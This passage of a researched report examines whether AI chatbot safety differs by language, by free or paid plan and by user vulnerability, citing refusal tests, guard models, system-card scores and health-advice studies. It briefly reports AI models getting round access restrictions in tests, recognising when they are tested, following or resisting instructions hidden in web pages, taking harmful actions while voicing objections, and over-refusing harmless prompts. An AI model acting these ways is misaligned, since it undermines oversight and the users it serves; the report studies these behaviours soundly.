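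The evidence from Aziz and colleagues is stronger because they changed the activations and saw refusals change. The other study reports correlations, and it notes that the way models split Amharic words may have distorted its measurements. But Aziz and colleagues didn't test Hausa or Twi, so the other, more pessimistic study is more relevant to someone writing in Hausa.

### Small adjustments at run time

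If a model already separates harmful from harmless requests, a repair doesn't have to teach it the difference. Aziz and colleagues built a small classifier that reads the activations as the model processes a prompt. When the classifier labels the prompt harmful, the program adds the harmfulness direction, which pushes the model towards refusing. Otherwise it removes the direction. The team trained the classifier mainly on high-resource languages and adjusted it for each of six low-resource languages with 32 harmful and 32 harmless prompts.

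| Model | Harmful prompts refused, before and after | Harmless prompts refused, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 70% → 91% | 10% → 11% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 29% → 63% | 14% → 20% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 33% → 48% | 6% → 7% |

Gemma came close to the 94.5% it achieved in high-resource languages, while Llama stayed far below its 83.5%. The repair increased response times by at most 2.2% and barely changed scores on a general-knowledge test. But the repair worked badly in some languages. Qwen2.5 already refused 40% of harmless Yoruba prompts, and the repair raised this to 49%.

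The method requires access to a model's activations, so outsiders can use it only on open models. A company can use it on its own models, but this experiment doesn't show whether it would help the much larger models behind the leading chatbots.

### Retraining

Other repairs change the model's weights. *MPO* (2025) measures how strongly a model prefers a safe answer to an unsafe one in its best language, usually English, and trains it to prefer safe answers as strongly in other languages. It beat earlier methods on three families of open models without reducing their general ability in those languages. *Multilingual Safety Alignment via Self-Distillation* (2026) needs only translated questions, so nobody has to write safe answers in each language. Its training questions cover ten languages, including Bengali and Hindi but no language native to sub-Saharan Africa.

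Banerjee and colleagues describe a method that finds the parts of a model most responsible for harmful answers in each language and retrains only those, about 3% of its weights. The method improved safety in all ten languages tested, including Swahili and Javanese.

Most retraining needs examples, which are hard to produce. Native speakers are expensive to recruit for unpleasant work, and a well-aligned model often refuses to translate a harmful prompt. *How I Aligned Your Model* avoids the refusals by replacing the dangerous words with a neutral label such as "illicit substance", translating the now harmless sentence, and then replacing the label with dangerous words in the new language. This method turned 2,500 English prompts into more than a million prompts in 44 languages. Training on them improved resistance to attacks and reduced over-refusal.

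The method also fills the gaps with innocent words, so that a model can learn not to refuse everything that sounds similar. But human reviewers agreed with only 65% of the "harmless" labels they checked, compared with 91% of the "harmful" ones, so training on the data could still teach a model to be too cautious. The failed update to the women's-health model showed that every repair needs testing in each language it affects.

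### Wider guard models

In *PolyGuard*, Kumar, Jain and colleagues (2025) trained a guard model on 1.91 million examples in 17 languages, about three-quarters of them machine-translated from English. On the team's own test, the best version of the model scored 87 for spotting harmful requests, compared with 68 for Llama Guard 3. The 17 languages include Czech and Swedish but none from sub-Saharan Africa.

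Qwen3Guard supports 119 languages, but Chinese and English make up almost half of its training data, and the 106 languages outside the top 13 share 5.64% of it. It still does much better than WildGuard. On the test described above, its largest version scored 92.1 in English and averaged 83.9 in the 30 less common languages.

Qwen3Guard can label a prompt safe, unsafe or controversial, and the scores above depend on treating controversial prompts as unsafe. If a company lets them through, the English score falls to 74.8 and the average for the less common languages to 43.9. A company could therefore choose a looser filter to please its English-speaking users and unknowingly remove much of the protection for speakers of the less common ones.

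Both models look worse in an outside test. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* measures how often they miss hateful statements that contain no slurs or swear words. Qwen3Guard's largest version missed 9% in English, 63% in Arabic and 77% in Hindi written in Latin letters. PolyGuard missed 1%, 16% and 40%, but it also flagged more than half of the harmless comparison sentences in every language. A larger Qwen3Guard was clearly better than a small one at separating hateful from harmless sentences in nine of the eleven languages tested, but barely better in Arabic and Latin-script Hindi.

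The researchers work mostly for a moderation company, and they used the models for something other than their intended job of checking requests to chatbots. Even so, Arabic is a major language with plenty of text and was one of the better-represented languages in Qwen3Guard's training data, so more data of the same kind may not be enough.

The other option is to translate each prompt into English and use an English filter. Lemofouet and colleagues report that this usually works better than a multilingual filter for low-resource languages. Banerjee and colleagues warn that translation errors can mislead the filter. Both may be right, since even the best method can make many mistakes. Lemofouet and colleagues also cite SEALGuard, a filter built for South-East Asian languages. It was 48% better than Llama Guard at stopping attacks, but its developers found that carelessly translated training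 data made performance worse.

### Why some languages cost more to serve

Models process text in *tokens*, which are whole words or pieces of words. The tokenizer that splits the text usually learns how from a collection dominated by English, so it keeps common English words whole but breaks words in other languages into fragments. Companies generally charge outside developers by the token, so the same message can cost more in one language than in another.

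*The Indic Token Tax in 2026* (Arimbur, Ghosh and Sam, 2026) compares 2,009 translated sentences. The tokenizer OpenAI has used since GPT-4o needs 1.57 times as many tokens for Hindi as for English. Two other Indian languages need even more, with 5 times as many as English for Odia and 13.7 times as many for Santali. The researchers estimate that a customer-service bot running on GPT-4o with 100,000 chats a month would cost about 57,000 rupees in English and 284,000 in Odia.

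Extra tokens also use up the model's *context window*, the amount of text it can take into account at once. Roy, Roy and Patel (2026), in *Measuring the Tokenization Premium*, found that Yoruba programming lessons needed 2.37 times as many tokens as English ones. A window of 128,000 tokens then holds only as much Yoruba as 54,000 tokens would hold in English. Yoruba uses the Latin alphabet, so an unfamiliar script isn't the only cause. (These Yoruba texts were machine translations with only light checking.)

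Splitting words into many tokens may also be linked to worse answers. In *The Token Tax* (2025), a study of 16 African languages, each extra token per word was associated with a drop in accuracy of up to 18.5 percentage points. The link was statistically significant in only about half of the comparisons, and languages whose words are split heavily also tend to have little training text, so the splitting may not cause the lower accuracy.

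The number of tokens a language needs depends heavily on the tokenizer's design. OpenAI's older tokenizer needed 4.78 times as many tokens for Hindi as for English, and the newer one cut this to 1.57. A recent tokenizer from the Indian company Sarvam needs only 1.43 times as many for Odia as for English. Arimbur and colleagues work for a company with its own tokenizer, but they published their token counts, so others can check them.

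Token costs are a poor excuse for missing safeguards. At GPT-4o's list price, machine-translating 2,500 safety prompts of ordinary sentence length into Odia would cost less than $4. Native speakers would still have to check the translations, which would cost much more, but that cost doesn't depend on how many tokens the text uses.

### Is neglect a spending decision?

Social media offers a precedent. In 2021, leaked documents showed that Facebook devoted 87% of its budget for fighting misinformation to the United States. Ranking Digital Rights (2021), a group that grades technology companies on human rights, contrasted that figure with the company's talk of serving more than 3 billion people. The New York Times reported that North Americans made up only about 10% of daily users. A Facebook spokesman told the paper that the figures were incomplete because they left out the company's fact-checking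 partners, most of which were outside the United States.

That objection is fair, since the 87% covers one budget and not all moderation. But other documents suggest that protection was poor in some places, regardless of how Facebook counted its spending. In *Meta in Myanmar, Part III*, Kissane quotes an internal study that found Facebook acted on only 0.23% of hate speech in Afghanistan. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* cites a review commissioned by Facebook, which concluded that before 2018 the company had not done enough to stop people using its platform to incite violence in Myanmar.

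The Facebook precedent shows that a rich company can serve a country for years without protecting people there properly. It doesn't show that AI companies are doing the same, and they rarely publish how they divide safety spending between languages. Cost should be less of an excuse for them, because Facebook needed moderators who could read each language, while a model's safeguards carry over at least partly from one language to another.

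Comparing companies gives better evidence. The best models from OpenAI and Anthropic refuse harmful requests about as reliably in Swahili and Bengali as in English, at least on standard tests. A company whose model still has a large gap in those languages can't plausibly claim that closing it is impossible, though a small developer may lack the money. No company has yet shown that it can give medical advice as well in Hausa as in English, so it is harder to say how much of that gap results from companies' choices.

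## Do free users get a less safe chatbot than paying users?

Free ChatGPT users probably get somewhat worse advice than subscribers. But the free model refuses harmful requests about as reliably as the paid one, and in a few categories OpenAI's own tests found it stricter. There is less direct evidence about other chatbots. Tests of many companies' models suggest that price is a weak guide to safety, and that who made the model and how recently matter more.

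A safety gap between free and paid plans is more clearly a company's choice than one between languages, because OpenAI could immediately give free users the paid model if it accepted the cost.

### Messages from people with psychosis

The best-known evidence of a gap between plans comes from psychiatry. In 2025 several news outlets reported on people whose psychotic symptoms, such as hearing voices or falsely believing that strangers were following them, had appeared or got worse while they were using ChatGPT. In *Evaluation of large language model chatbot responses to psychotic prompts*, published in JAMA Psychiatry in March 2026, Elaine Shen and colleagues tested how ChatGPT responds to someone with such symptoms.

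Shen and colleagues wrote 79 messages that someone with psychosis might plausibly send, covering delusions, suspicion, grandiosity, hallucinations and disorganised speech. They paired each one with a control message of similar length and style but no psychotic content. On 28 and 29 August 2025, they sent all 158 messages to three versions of ChatGPT. Two were paid versions, GPT-5 Auto (the default for subscribers at the time) and GPT-4o (the previous default). The third was "Free", defined in the dataset they released in 2025 as the version anyone could use without an account. People with a free account may have had a different version.

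Two clinicians then rated the 474 replies without knowing which version had produced them. They scored each reply 0 if it was completely appropriate, 1 if somewhat appropriate and 2 if completely inappropriate. When the clinicians differed by one point, the researchers kept the lower score.

All three versions did far worse on the psychotic messages than on the controls. News coverage reported two figures for the free version, 26 and 43, and both are easy to misread.

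Both are *odds ratios*. The odds of something are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't:

odds = p / (1 − p)

The odds ratio of 26 means that the free version's odds of a worse rating were 26 times as high for psychotic messages as for control messages. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so a 50% chance has odds of 1 and a 5% chance has odds of about 0.053. The ratio does not mean that the free version was 26 times worse than the paid one, though a reader could easily think so from the headline of Dolan (2026), *ChatGPT's free version is 26 times more likely to respond inappropriately*. The article itself gives the right comparison.

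The two figures differ because Shen and colleagues analysed the same ratings in two ways. Their main analysis put all three versions into one statistical model, and a secondary analysis treated each version separately.

| Version | All versions together | Each version separately |
|---|---|---|
| Free | 25.8 (12.5 to 53.7) | 43.4 (18.4 to 112.8) |
| GPT-4o (older paid default) | not reported in the abstract | 14.2 (6.1 to 37.2) |
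| GPT-5 Auto (paid default) | 8.5 (3.1 to 23.8) | 9.1 (4.2 to 21.0) |

The brackets hold 95% confidence intervals, which are wide because each version answered only 158 messages. Both the separate and the joint figures are reasonable to cite. Psychiatric News Alert's *ChatGPT Unwittingly Reinforces Users’ Psychotic Ideations* (2026) used the separate ones, and Amandeep Jutla, who co-wrote the study, used the joint ones when talking to Dolan.

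The intervals for the free version and GPT-5 overlap in both columns, as JAMA Network noted in its press release on the study (2026). But two estimates can differ significantly even when their intervals overlap a little, so a direct comparison is needed to tell whether the versions differ. In the main analysis, which included one, the increase in odds from control to psychotic messages was about a third as large for GPT-5 as for the free version (ratio 0.33, interval 0.16 to 0.68). Chance alone is unlikely to explain that difference.

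Odds ratios make the gap sound bigger to most people than percentages would. If, hypothetically, both versions gave a less than fully appropriate reply to 5% of the control messages, the main analysis would imply that the free version did so for about 58% of the psychotic messages and GPT-5 for about 31%. Someone with psychosis would then be a little under twice as likely to get a poor reply from the free version as from GPT-5, which is a serious gap but far smaller than 26-fold.

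Subscribers who stayed with GPT-4o were not clearly better off than people who paid nothing. Jutla told Dolan that GPT-4o and GPT-5 were statistically indistinguishable, and that the only meaningful difference was between the free version and paid GPT-5.

The researchers sent each message once, in a fresh conversation. Many of the reported cases involved very long conversations, in which safeguards tend to weaken, so Jutla thinks the study may understate the problem. Nobody knows whether long conversations would widen or narrow the gap between plans. OpenAI has also replaced all of these versions, so although the study is good evidence that a gap existed in August 2025, it is weak evidence about the gap's size today.

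### OpenAI's scores for its free and paid models

Newer figures come from OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), a *system card*, which is a developer's published report on a model's safety tests and safeguards. It covers the two models that ChatGPT adopted in August 2026: GPT-5.6 Sol for subscribers and the smaller GPT-5.6 Luna for free users and those on the low-cost Go plan.

For most safety tests, OpenAI used difficult prompts modelled on real conversations and measured the share of answers that stayed within its content rules. For medical advice, it used HealthBench, a set of health conversations, and graded the answers against criteria written by doctors. All scores below are out of 100, and higher is better.

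| Test | Sol (paid) | Luna (free) |
|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 93.4 | 93.2 |
| Violent wrongdoing | 95.9 | 95.7 |
| Hate | 98.2 | 96.5 |
| Extremism | 90.6 | 92.5 |
| Sexual content | 91.4 | 97.4 |
| Gore | 76.5 | 86.5 |
| HealthBench | 55.0 | 53.3 |
| HealthBench Professional | 54.0 | 44.1 |

The two models follow content rules about equally well, and where they differ noticeably, the free one does better. Sol broke the rules on sexual content in 8.6% of answers, while Luna, the free model, did so in 2.6%. OpenAI adds a separate filter against graphic erotic content, so users may never see those answers. On the six tests of how the models treat under-18s, their scores were never more than 1.3 points apart.

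The free and paid models differ most on HealthBench Professional, where the paid model leads by almost ten points. The free model seems to refuse the right requests about as reliably as the paid one, but it gives weaker answers to hard medical questions.

These scores are limited evidence. OpenAI tested its own models, without the filters around them and at their lowest reasoning settings, where they spend the least time working through a question. It checked whether each model differed significantly from its predecessor, not whether Sol and Luna differed from each other, so a gap of a point or two between them could be chance.

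In a test using long simulated conversations about self-harm, the August update kept the two plans level but made both worse. About 3% of messages from GPT-5.5 Instant, the model that Sol and Luna replaced, had broken the rules, compared with 10% of Sol's and 9% of Luna's. OpenAI called Sol's decline statistically significant, but said it saw no rise in bad answers when it tried the model on real users.

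Models that refuse equally often can also pose unequal risks to other people, because a stronger model can do more damage when its safeguards fail. In OpenAI's tests of simulated break-ins to computer networks, Sol succeeded in 10 of 12 scenarios and Luna in 8 of 13. An attacker who gets past the safeguards would therefore prefer Sol, the paid model. Potential victims of misuse are probably better off because the free model is the weaker one.

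### The gap in health advice

More than 300 million people a week ask ChatGPT about their health, according to OpenAI's *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026), and more than nine in ten ChatGPT users don't pay. A small gap in the quality of medical advice therefore affects a lot of people.

An ordinary patient would probably notice a smaller difference than the ten-point gap, though, because HealthBench Professional tests the kinds of task that clinicians bring to a chatbot. On the general version of HealthBench, which is closer to what a patient with tuberculosis would ask, Sol led by only 1.7 points, and by 2.7 on a harder selection of those conversations. The difference could be larger for someone writing in Hausa. In the test by Oladimeji and colleagues, small models trailed a leading commercial model by about four times as much in Hausa as in English.

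Factual errors follow a similar pattern. OpenAI's *Improving GPT‑5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* (2026) reports that, on difficult medical, legal and financial prompts, answers with at least one error were 62% less common with Luna than with GPT-5.5 Instant and 68% less common with Sol. For every 100 faulty answers from the old model, there would be 38 from Luna and 32 from Sol, so the free model's error rate was about a fifth higher. In the system card's results for general factual questions and for conversations in which users had complained of mistakes, Luna cut error rates by roughly 30% and Sol by roughly 60%, which leaves Luna with about 75% more errors. It is somewhat reassuring that the gap was smallest on medical, legal and financial prompts, where mistakes do the most harm.

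The gap has also changed a lot within a year. By OpenAI's account, there was hardly any gap in June 2026. OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026) reported that GPT-5.5 Instant, which was available to every free user, performed about as well as the company's best reasoning models on its hardest health tests. OpenAI also found that a panel of doctors preferred the model's answers to health questions over answers that other doctors wrote with unlimited time and internet access but no AI.

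Five weeks later, OpenAI let American users connect their medical records to ChatGPT on every plan, but subscribers got GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI called "our strongest model yet for health", while free users stayed on GPT-5.5 Instant. The technology site The Decoder responded with an article called *ChatGPT will give you worse health advice if you don't pay*. The headline was correct on the benchmarks, but the gap opened because subscribers' advice got better, not because free users' advice had got worse since June. People disagree about whether that wrongs anyone.

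Free users then caught up part of the way. In the August card, GPT-5.5 Instant scored 38.4 on HealthBench Professional and Sol scored 54.0. Moving free users to Luna, which scored 44.1, shrank the gap from 15.6 points to 9.9. The 15.6 is only a rough guide to the gap in July, because subscribers then had an earlier version of Sol. The next free model, GPT-6 Luna, scored 48.2 in October, still below Sol's August score.

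Subscribers can also widen the gap themselves with a slider that controls how long the model thinks, while free users have a single Think button. OpenAI ran its safety tests at the lowest setting because most people use it, so the results are of little use for comparing the two plans when users make the model think longer.

### The October models

OpenAI began giving subscribers GPT-6 Sol on 7 October 2026 and free users GPT-6 Luna the next day, according to 华尔街见闻's *GPT-6今起免费用，拒答变少，话变多了* (2026), a Chinese news report. OpenAI's help page for the free plan still named GPT-5.6 Luna, so the rollout may have been slow or the page out of date. Neither GPT-6 model is the company's strongest, and OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑6 Sol and Luna* presents both as cheaper alternatives to GPT-6 Astra.

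The scores come from the system card for the update, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026). On self-harm, as 华尔街见闻 reports, the paid model fell from 93.4 to 89.6 and the free one from 93.2 to 90.1. The two plans were still almost level, but both models now broke the rules about half as often again as before. Luna also lost much of its earlier strictness, dropping from 97.1 to 89.9 on sexual content and from 86.7 to 81.2 on gore. (OpenAI had rerun some of the older tests, which is why these starting scores differ slightly from the ones in August.)

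The largest fall was on a test of emotional reliance among under-18s, which roughly measures whether the model encourages a teenager to depend on it too much. Luna's score fell from 92.7 to 73.4, so its failure rate rose from about 7% to 27%. Sol also got significantly worse on this test, and both models scored lower on sexual content and age-restricted products for under-18s.

OpenAI attributes the results to the new models being more willing to answer factual questions on sensitive subjects. That may be true, but encouraging a lonely 14-year-old to rely on a chatbot doesn't seem much like answering a factual question. OpenAI's reviewers judged most of the violations to be mild, and the company uses an extra filter for users under 18. The tests also use deliberately hard cases, so a teenager would not see failures in a quarter of ordinary chats.

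Outside testing gives some reason to doubt that the product makes up for the model's weaknesses. In the Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* (2026), testers tried more than 4,000 prompts before and after OpenAI launched a teen mode in August, and rated ChatGPT an "Unacceptable Risk" for everyone under 18. The testers explicitly discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen accounts linked to a parent, and no parent got an alert. The institute published the assessment on 7 October, just as the new models arrived, so its results mostly describe the GPT-5.6 period, when the lab scores looked better.

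The card also reports how well the models resist attacks, and here the paid model does slightly better. One test hides instructions in material the model reads, such as a web page, to see whether the model follows them. Sol resisted 97.1% of these attacks and Luna 95.8%, according to 鲍 in *OpenAI：GPT-6在面对越狱攻击时表现出更强的抵御能力*, so about one and a half times as many attacks succeeded against Luna.

The paid model, Sol, is more capable than Luna but behaved worse on another test. OpenAI set tasks in which something blocked the model's access, and checked whether it got round the restriction. At the highest reasoning setting, Sol did so 28% of the time and Luna 15.9%. OpenAI warns that the models increasingly recognise when they are being tested and sometimes cite this as an excuse, so the figures may not reflect real use.

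These scores may already be out of date. OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page lists a further update to GPT-6 Luna on 29 October, and OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), from 17 November, covers new versions of Astra and Sol but not Luna. Outsiders find it harder to compare a company's free and paid models when the company tests them in separate reports, because the prompts and graders can change between reports.

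### Price, size and openness

Comparing two OpenAI models can't show whether expensive models are safer in general. *Lumen-bench* (2026) comes closer to answering that question because it covers 30 models from nine providers, sorted by what developers pay to use them.

The researchers gave each model the role of an office assistant with 21 ordinary tools, such as one for handling job candidates and one for sending messages. They then asked it to do something clearly wrong. In one scenario, the user complains about maternity leave and tells the assistant to show only male candidates for the next vacancies, without recording why. The 108 scenarios were run in five languages and with various kinds of social pressure, for a total of 194,400 trials. The researchers measured whether the model took the harmful action. This matters because in 8.6% of the cases where a model used a tool substantively,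 it refused or raised an ethical objection but also took a harmful action.

The premium models had the lowest median rate of harmful actions, but some cheap models also had low rates and some expensive ones didn't. A low rate can also mean that a model is bad at using tools, so the team tested the models on harmless tasks too, and they completed 82.8% of them.

Half of the trials included a much cheaper safeguard, a short instruction to weigh requests carefully and refuse harmful ones. Harmful actions occurred in 2.8% of those trials and 13.6% of the rest. A company that puts a weaker model on its free plan can add such an instruction for almost nothing, so the cost of running a large model doesn't explain every safety gap between plans.

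*Lumen-bench* gives little support to the idea that cheaper models have larger safety gaps between languages. Across all 30 models, harmful actions were more common in Hindi and Portuguese than in English when models had the ethical instruction. Within each price tier, however, no difference between languages was statistically significant after the researchers corrected for multiple tests. Each tier contains few models, so a real gap could easily go undetected. Some individual models did have large gaps. With the instruction, for example, Llama-3.1-8B took the harmful action in 1.2% of English trials and 40.2% of Hindi ones.

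Three of the four researchers work for Maritaca AI, whose models were among those tested. Software translated the scenarios from Portuguese, and bilingual people did not systematically check the translations. This is a bigger concern for the language results than for the comparison of price tiers.

Larger models seem slightly safer than smaller ones from the same company. Across the four languages of *AIR-BENCH Live*, Llama 3.3 70B scored 0.64 out of 1, while the much smaller Llama 3 8B scored 0.53. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.60, and the cheaper Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.53. In English alone, though, Flash scored slightly higher than Pro (0.65 versus 0.63).

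The differences between companies are far larger. Claude Haiku 4.5, Anthropic's small, cheap model, scored 0.89, well above Gemini 2.5 Pro and every other large model on the list except GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. Mistral Large scored lowest, at 0.17. A person who uses a free chatbot built on Haiku may get stronger refusals than someone who pays for a chatbot built on another company's larger model.

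The model's age matters too. GPT-4o scored 0.57 and GPT-5.5 scored 1.00. ChatGPT subscribers got GPT-4o by default until August 2025, and within a year free users had a model from the GPT-5.5 generation. On this kind of test, free users gained more from waiting that year than they would have from subscribing at the start of it. This is somewhat reassuring, but later improvements don't help a free user who is in a crisis now.

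Closed models tend to score higher than open ones, and every model above 0.7 on *AIR-BENCH Live* was closed. But Llama 3.3 70B, which is open, beat Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o, so openness predicts a particular model's behavior no better than price does. The bigger difference may be that the company running a closed model can put filters and monitoring around it for everyone, while each person who runs an open model decides whether to have any.

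Free ChatGPT users seem to lack access to the best available answers to hard questions, and these tests reveal little about that. HealthBench scores for each company's free and paid models, at the settings people use, would be useful.

### When paying buys looser limits

Some people see fewer limits as part of what they pay for. In September 2025, ChatGPT subscribers who had chosen GPT-4o complained that the app was moving them to a more cautious model when a conversation turned emotional. OpenAI had introduced the switch to protect people in distress. The subscribers reasonably objected to being moved without a clear explanation. But if OpenAI had let people pay to turn the switch off, a subscriber in a crisis could have ended up with less protection than someone on the free plan.

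The clearest case of looser limits for paying customers involves xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. Around the start of 2026, people used its Grok chatbot on the social network X to make sexualised pictures of real women and children without their consent. In January, xAI responded by restricting image generation and editing on X to paying subscribers. The British government objected that this turned making unlawful images into a premium service. Within days, xAI also blocked all users, including subscribers, from using Grok on X to edit pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing.

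A paywall has some value as a safeguard, because fewer people can use the tool and a payment card makes them easier to trace. But the people who needed protection were the ones in the pictures Grok made, and restricting who could make those pictures helped them only by reducing the number of attempts. A researcher who counted only refusals would have found that free users seemed to have the safer chatbot.

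There is no sign that OpenAI intended Sol's lower scores for sexual content and gore in August, though they could look like a milder version of the same thing. Two months later, Luna's scores had fallen too.

### Adverts, data and memory

Free users see adverts as well as getting a weaker model. According to Engadget's *ChatGPT* (2026), OpenAI shows adverts on the free plan and the $8-a-month Go plan but not on plans costing $20 or more. They appear in a separate section below the answer. OpenAI says it leaves them out of conversations on sensitive subjects such as health and mental wellbeing, but this depends on how well its software recognises those subjects.

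By default, OpenAI also trains its models on free users' conversations, though these users can turn this off in the settings. If someone on any plan connects their medical records to ChatGPT, OpenAI says it doesn't use the records, or conversations that draw on them, for training or ad targeting.

Other limits on the free plan could affect safety more directly. Engadget reports that free users get a smaller context window, more limited memory, and a smaller default model for voice conversations. If a user mentioned a drug allergy an hour earlier and the chatbot can no longer access that message, it may give dangerous advice, even if it would have answered correctly with the full conversation.

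Since August, free users have been able to send unlimited text messages. This helps someone with many questions about their treatment, but it also removes a limit that used to interrupt very long conversations, where OpenAI says its safeguards are most likely to weaken.

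## Do the people most at risk get more protection or less?

OpenAI gives teenagers extra protection, though outside testers found parts of it fail. Adults who are ill, have little schooling or live far from a doctor mostly get the same safeguards as everyone else, and some tests suggest they get worse answers. Even when their answers are just as good, they face more danger because often nobody is there to catch a mistake.

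### Real health conversations in four countries

Most safety tests use invented prompts, so they can't measure how often real people get dangerous advice. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella (2026), in *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?*, used real conversations. They paid 1,252 ChatGPT users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan, recruited through the crowdsourcing site Clickworker, to donate their complete chat histories. A program on each user's computer removed names and email addresses before the histories were donated. The histories run from December 2022 to February 2026 and contain 202,590 conversations, 15,555 of them about health.

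Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro rated each of ChatGPT's replies in those conversations on how likely it was to cause harm, how serious the harm would be and how good the warnings were, then gave the reply an overall safety score from 1 to 7. The researchers gave each conversation the score of its worst reply and counted 3 or below as high-risk.

Between 20.6% and 26.3% of the health conversations were high-risk, depending on the country. Most conversations scored well (the median was 6), but more than half of the people who asked about health had at least one high-risk conversation. The subject mattered far more than the user's age or sex. General health questions led to a high-risk conversation 8% to 12% of the time, compared with 40% to 48% for questions about managing a particular illness or its medicines.

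One of the researchers read 128 of the high-risk conversations to see what had gone wrong. In 56 of them, ChatGPT failed to send the user to a professional or played down the urgency. For example, it suggested diet and exercise to someone with severe anaemia, which could have delayed urgent care. Some of the advice endangered people other than the user. In one conversation, ChatGPT advised against screening a baby for tuberculosis who had been exposed to an active case.

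Advice that is safe for most people can be dangerous for the person asking. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella therefore had Gemini rescore some conversations using a health profile compiled from the user's earlier chats. They could do this for 5,657 conversations, which were already riskier than average.

| Country | High-risk, all health conversations | High-risk, conversations with a profile, judged without it | The same conversations, judged with it |
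|---|---|---|---|
| India | 21.5% | 29.3% | 44.4% |
| Brazil | 22.3% | 26.1% | 42.7% |
| Nigeria | 20.6% | 38.3% | 51.8% |
| Pakistan | 26.3% | 36.5% | 51.1% |

About a quarter of the conversations that had looked safe became high-risk once Gemini had the user's profile. Fitness advice changed the most. In one case, ChatGPT recommended heavy weightlifting, which is ordinary advice for toning muscles but could cause a hernia in this user because of past surgery on the small intestine.

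The second set of scores may be too harsh. Gemini had to go through the user's possible vulnerabilities one by one, and could take a point off the overall score for very vulnerable users. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella reply that the separate ratings for likelihood, severity and warnings all moved in the same direction, though their definitions hadn't changed. That is only partly reassuring, because Gemini gave those ratings just after listing the user's vulnerabilities.

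ChatGPT also may not have had access to the earlier chats, especially before OpenAI added memory across conversations in 2024. So the higher figures are better evidence that the advice was dangerous for these users than that ChatGPT failed to use information it had.

All of these rates depend on an AI judge, Gemini. The researcher who read the 128 conversations found a concrete fault in every one, but was explaining ratings Gemini had already given. A panel of doctors might have disagreed with some of those ratings. The donors were paid volunteers comfortable with technology, and those in India and Pakistan were mostly young men, so the rates don't describe whole countries.

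The study's biggest limitation on the question of fairness is that it included nobody in a rich country. If Gemini had judged health conversations from London in the same way, it might also have flagged a fifth of them. The study shows that people in these four countries are exposed to a lot of risky advice, but it can't show that they get worse advice than people elsewhere.

### Newer and smaller models

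Roy Chowdhury and Garimella checked whether the advice improved as OpenAI replaced its models, using the 14,420 health conversations that were each handled by a single major model. In all four countries, the high-risk share rose with each model from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4o, GPT-5 and GPT-5.1, though GPT-4o and GPT-5 were almost level. The rise was largest in Brazil, from 6.2% to 34.6%, and smallest in Pakistan, from 22.2% to 37.1%. GPT-5.2, the newest model in the data, had much lower rates than GPT-5.1 in India (13.8%) and Nigeria (10.0%) but was still at 29.7% in Brazil, though it handled as few as 30 conversations in some countries.

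People may have brought harder questions to the later models, but the pattern held after the researchers adjusted for subject and country. It also held among the 240 people who had asked both models about their health, where the high-risk share was 19.0% for GPT-5 and 27.8% for GPT-5.1.

The scoring method may explain some of the rise. Each conversation takes the score of its worst reply, so a longer one is more likely to be scored high-risk. If every reply had a 5% chance of being high-risk, about 14% of three-reply conversations would be high-risk, compared with 40% of ten-reply ones. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella suggest that newer models refuse less often and may keep people talking for longer. They conclude only that the risk did not fall as OpenAI upgraded ChatGPT, which seems right. This doesn't contradict OpenAI's own tests, in which doctors preferred GPT-5.5 Instant's health answers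 to those of other doctors, because the histories end before that model's release.

The "mini" models did worse than the full-sized ones. GPT-5 mini's high-risk share was between 30.1% and 40.6%, depending on the country, while GPT-5's was between 19.0% and 24.3%. If people on the free plan got the mini models more often, part of this difference would be a safety gap between plans. But the study doesn't compare plans, and people who got a mini model may have differed from other users in other ways.

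A small model can be relatively safe. In *Between Help and Harm*, Arnaiz-Rodriguez, Baidal and colleagues (2026) sent five models 2,046 messages that suggested a mental health crisis, such as suicidal thoughts or drug withdrawal. GPT-5 nano, which is smaller than GPT-5 mini, very rarely gave harmful replies, while the older GPT-4o mini did so much more often. How OpenAI trained each model seems to have mattered more than its size.

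### Why the same mistake does more harm in some places

Suppose a chatbot makes exactly as many mistakes in Kano as in London. People in Kano could still suffer more harm from it, because harm depends on what happens after the answer. A simple model multiplies three numbers:

harm rate = e × r × b

Here e is the share of answers that are unsafe, r is the chance that the user acts on an unsafe answer (*reliance*), and b is the chance that nobody then catches the mistake in time (*lack of backup*).

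In a hypothetical example, 5% of an AI's answers about medicines are unsafe in both London and Kano. In London, 30% of people act on an unsafe answer, and someone catches the mistake in all but 20% of those cases, because most patients have a clinic that notices missed appointments or a pharmacist who asks questions. The harm rate is 0.05 × 0.3 × 0.2, or 3 in every 1,000 answers. In Kano, where it is harder to see a doctor, 60% act on the answer and nobody catches the mistake in 70% of those cases. The harm rate there is 21 in 1,000, seven times as high.

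These numbers are invented, but some people do have much less backup than others. Arnaiz-Rodriguez and colleagues report that nearly half of the world's people live in countries with fewer than one psychiatrist per 100,000 people, and that sub-Saharan Africa has fewer than one per 500,000. It is harder to guess who relies more on a chatbot's advice. People with no doctor nearby have more reason to act on it, but some of them may trust it less.

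The three factors can also rise together. If the chatbot were wrong twice as often in Hausa, the harm rate in Kano would be 14 times London's, and a test that measures only the error rate, e, would miss most of this difference. Even if the error rate were 5% in both cities, Kano's would have to fall to about 0.7% to make the harm equal, with everything else unchanged.

The model leaves out how severe each harm is and how much good the correct answers do. A correct answer is also worth more to someone who can't see a doctor, so a high harm rate doesn't prove that people in Kano would be better off without the chatbot.

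It does suggest that a good answer may need to include more information in some places than in others. "See your doctor" lowers b a lot for someone with a doctor and hardly at all for someone without one. A person who lives a day's journey from a clinic needs to know which symptoms are worth the trip and what to do in the meantime. Gemini's scoring rules gave credit for referring users to professionals, so some replies may have scored too high despite being of little use to the people who got them.

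### When the model knows who is asking

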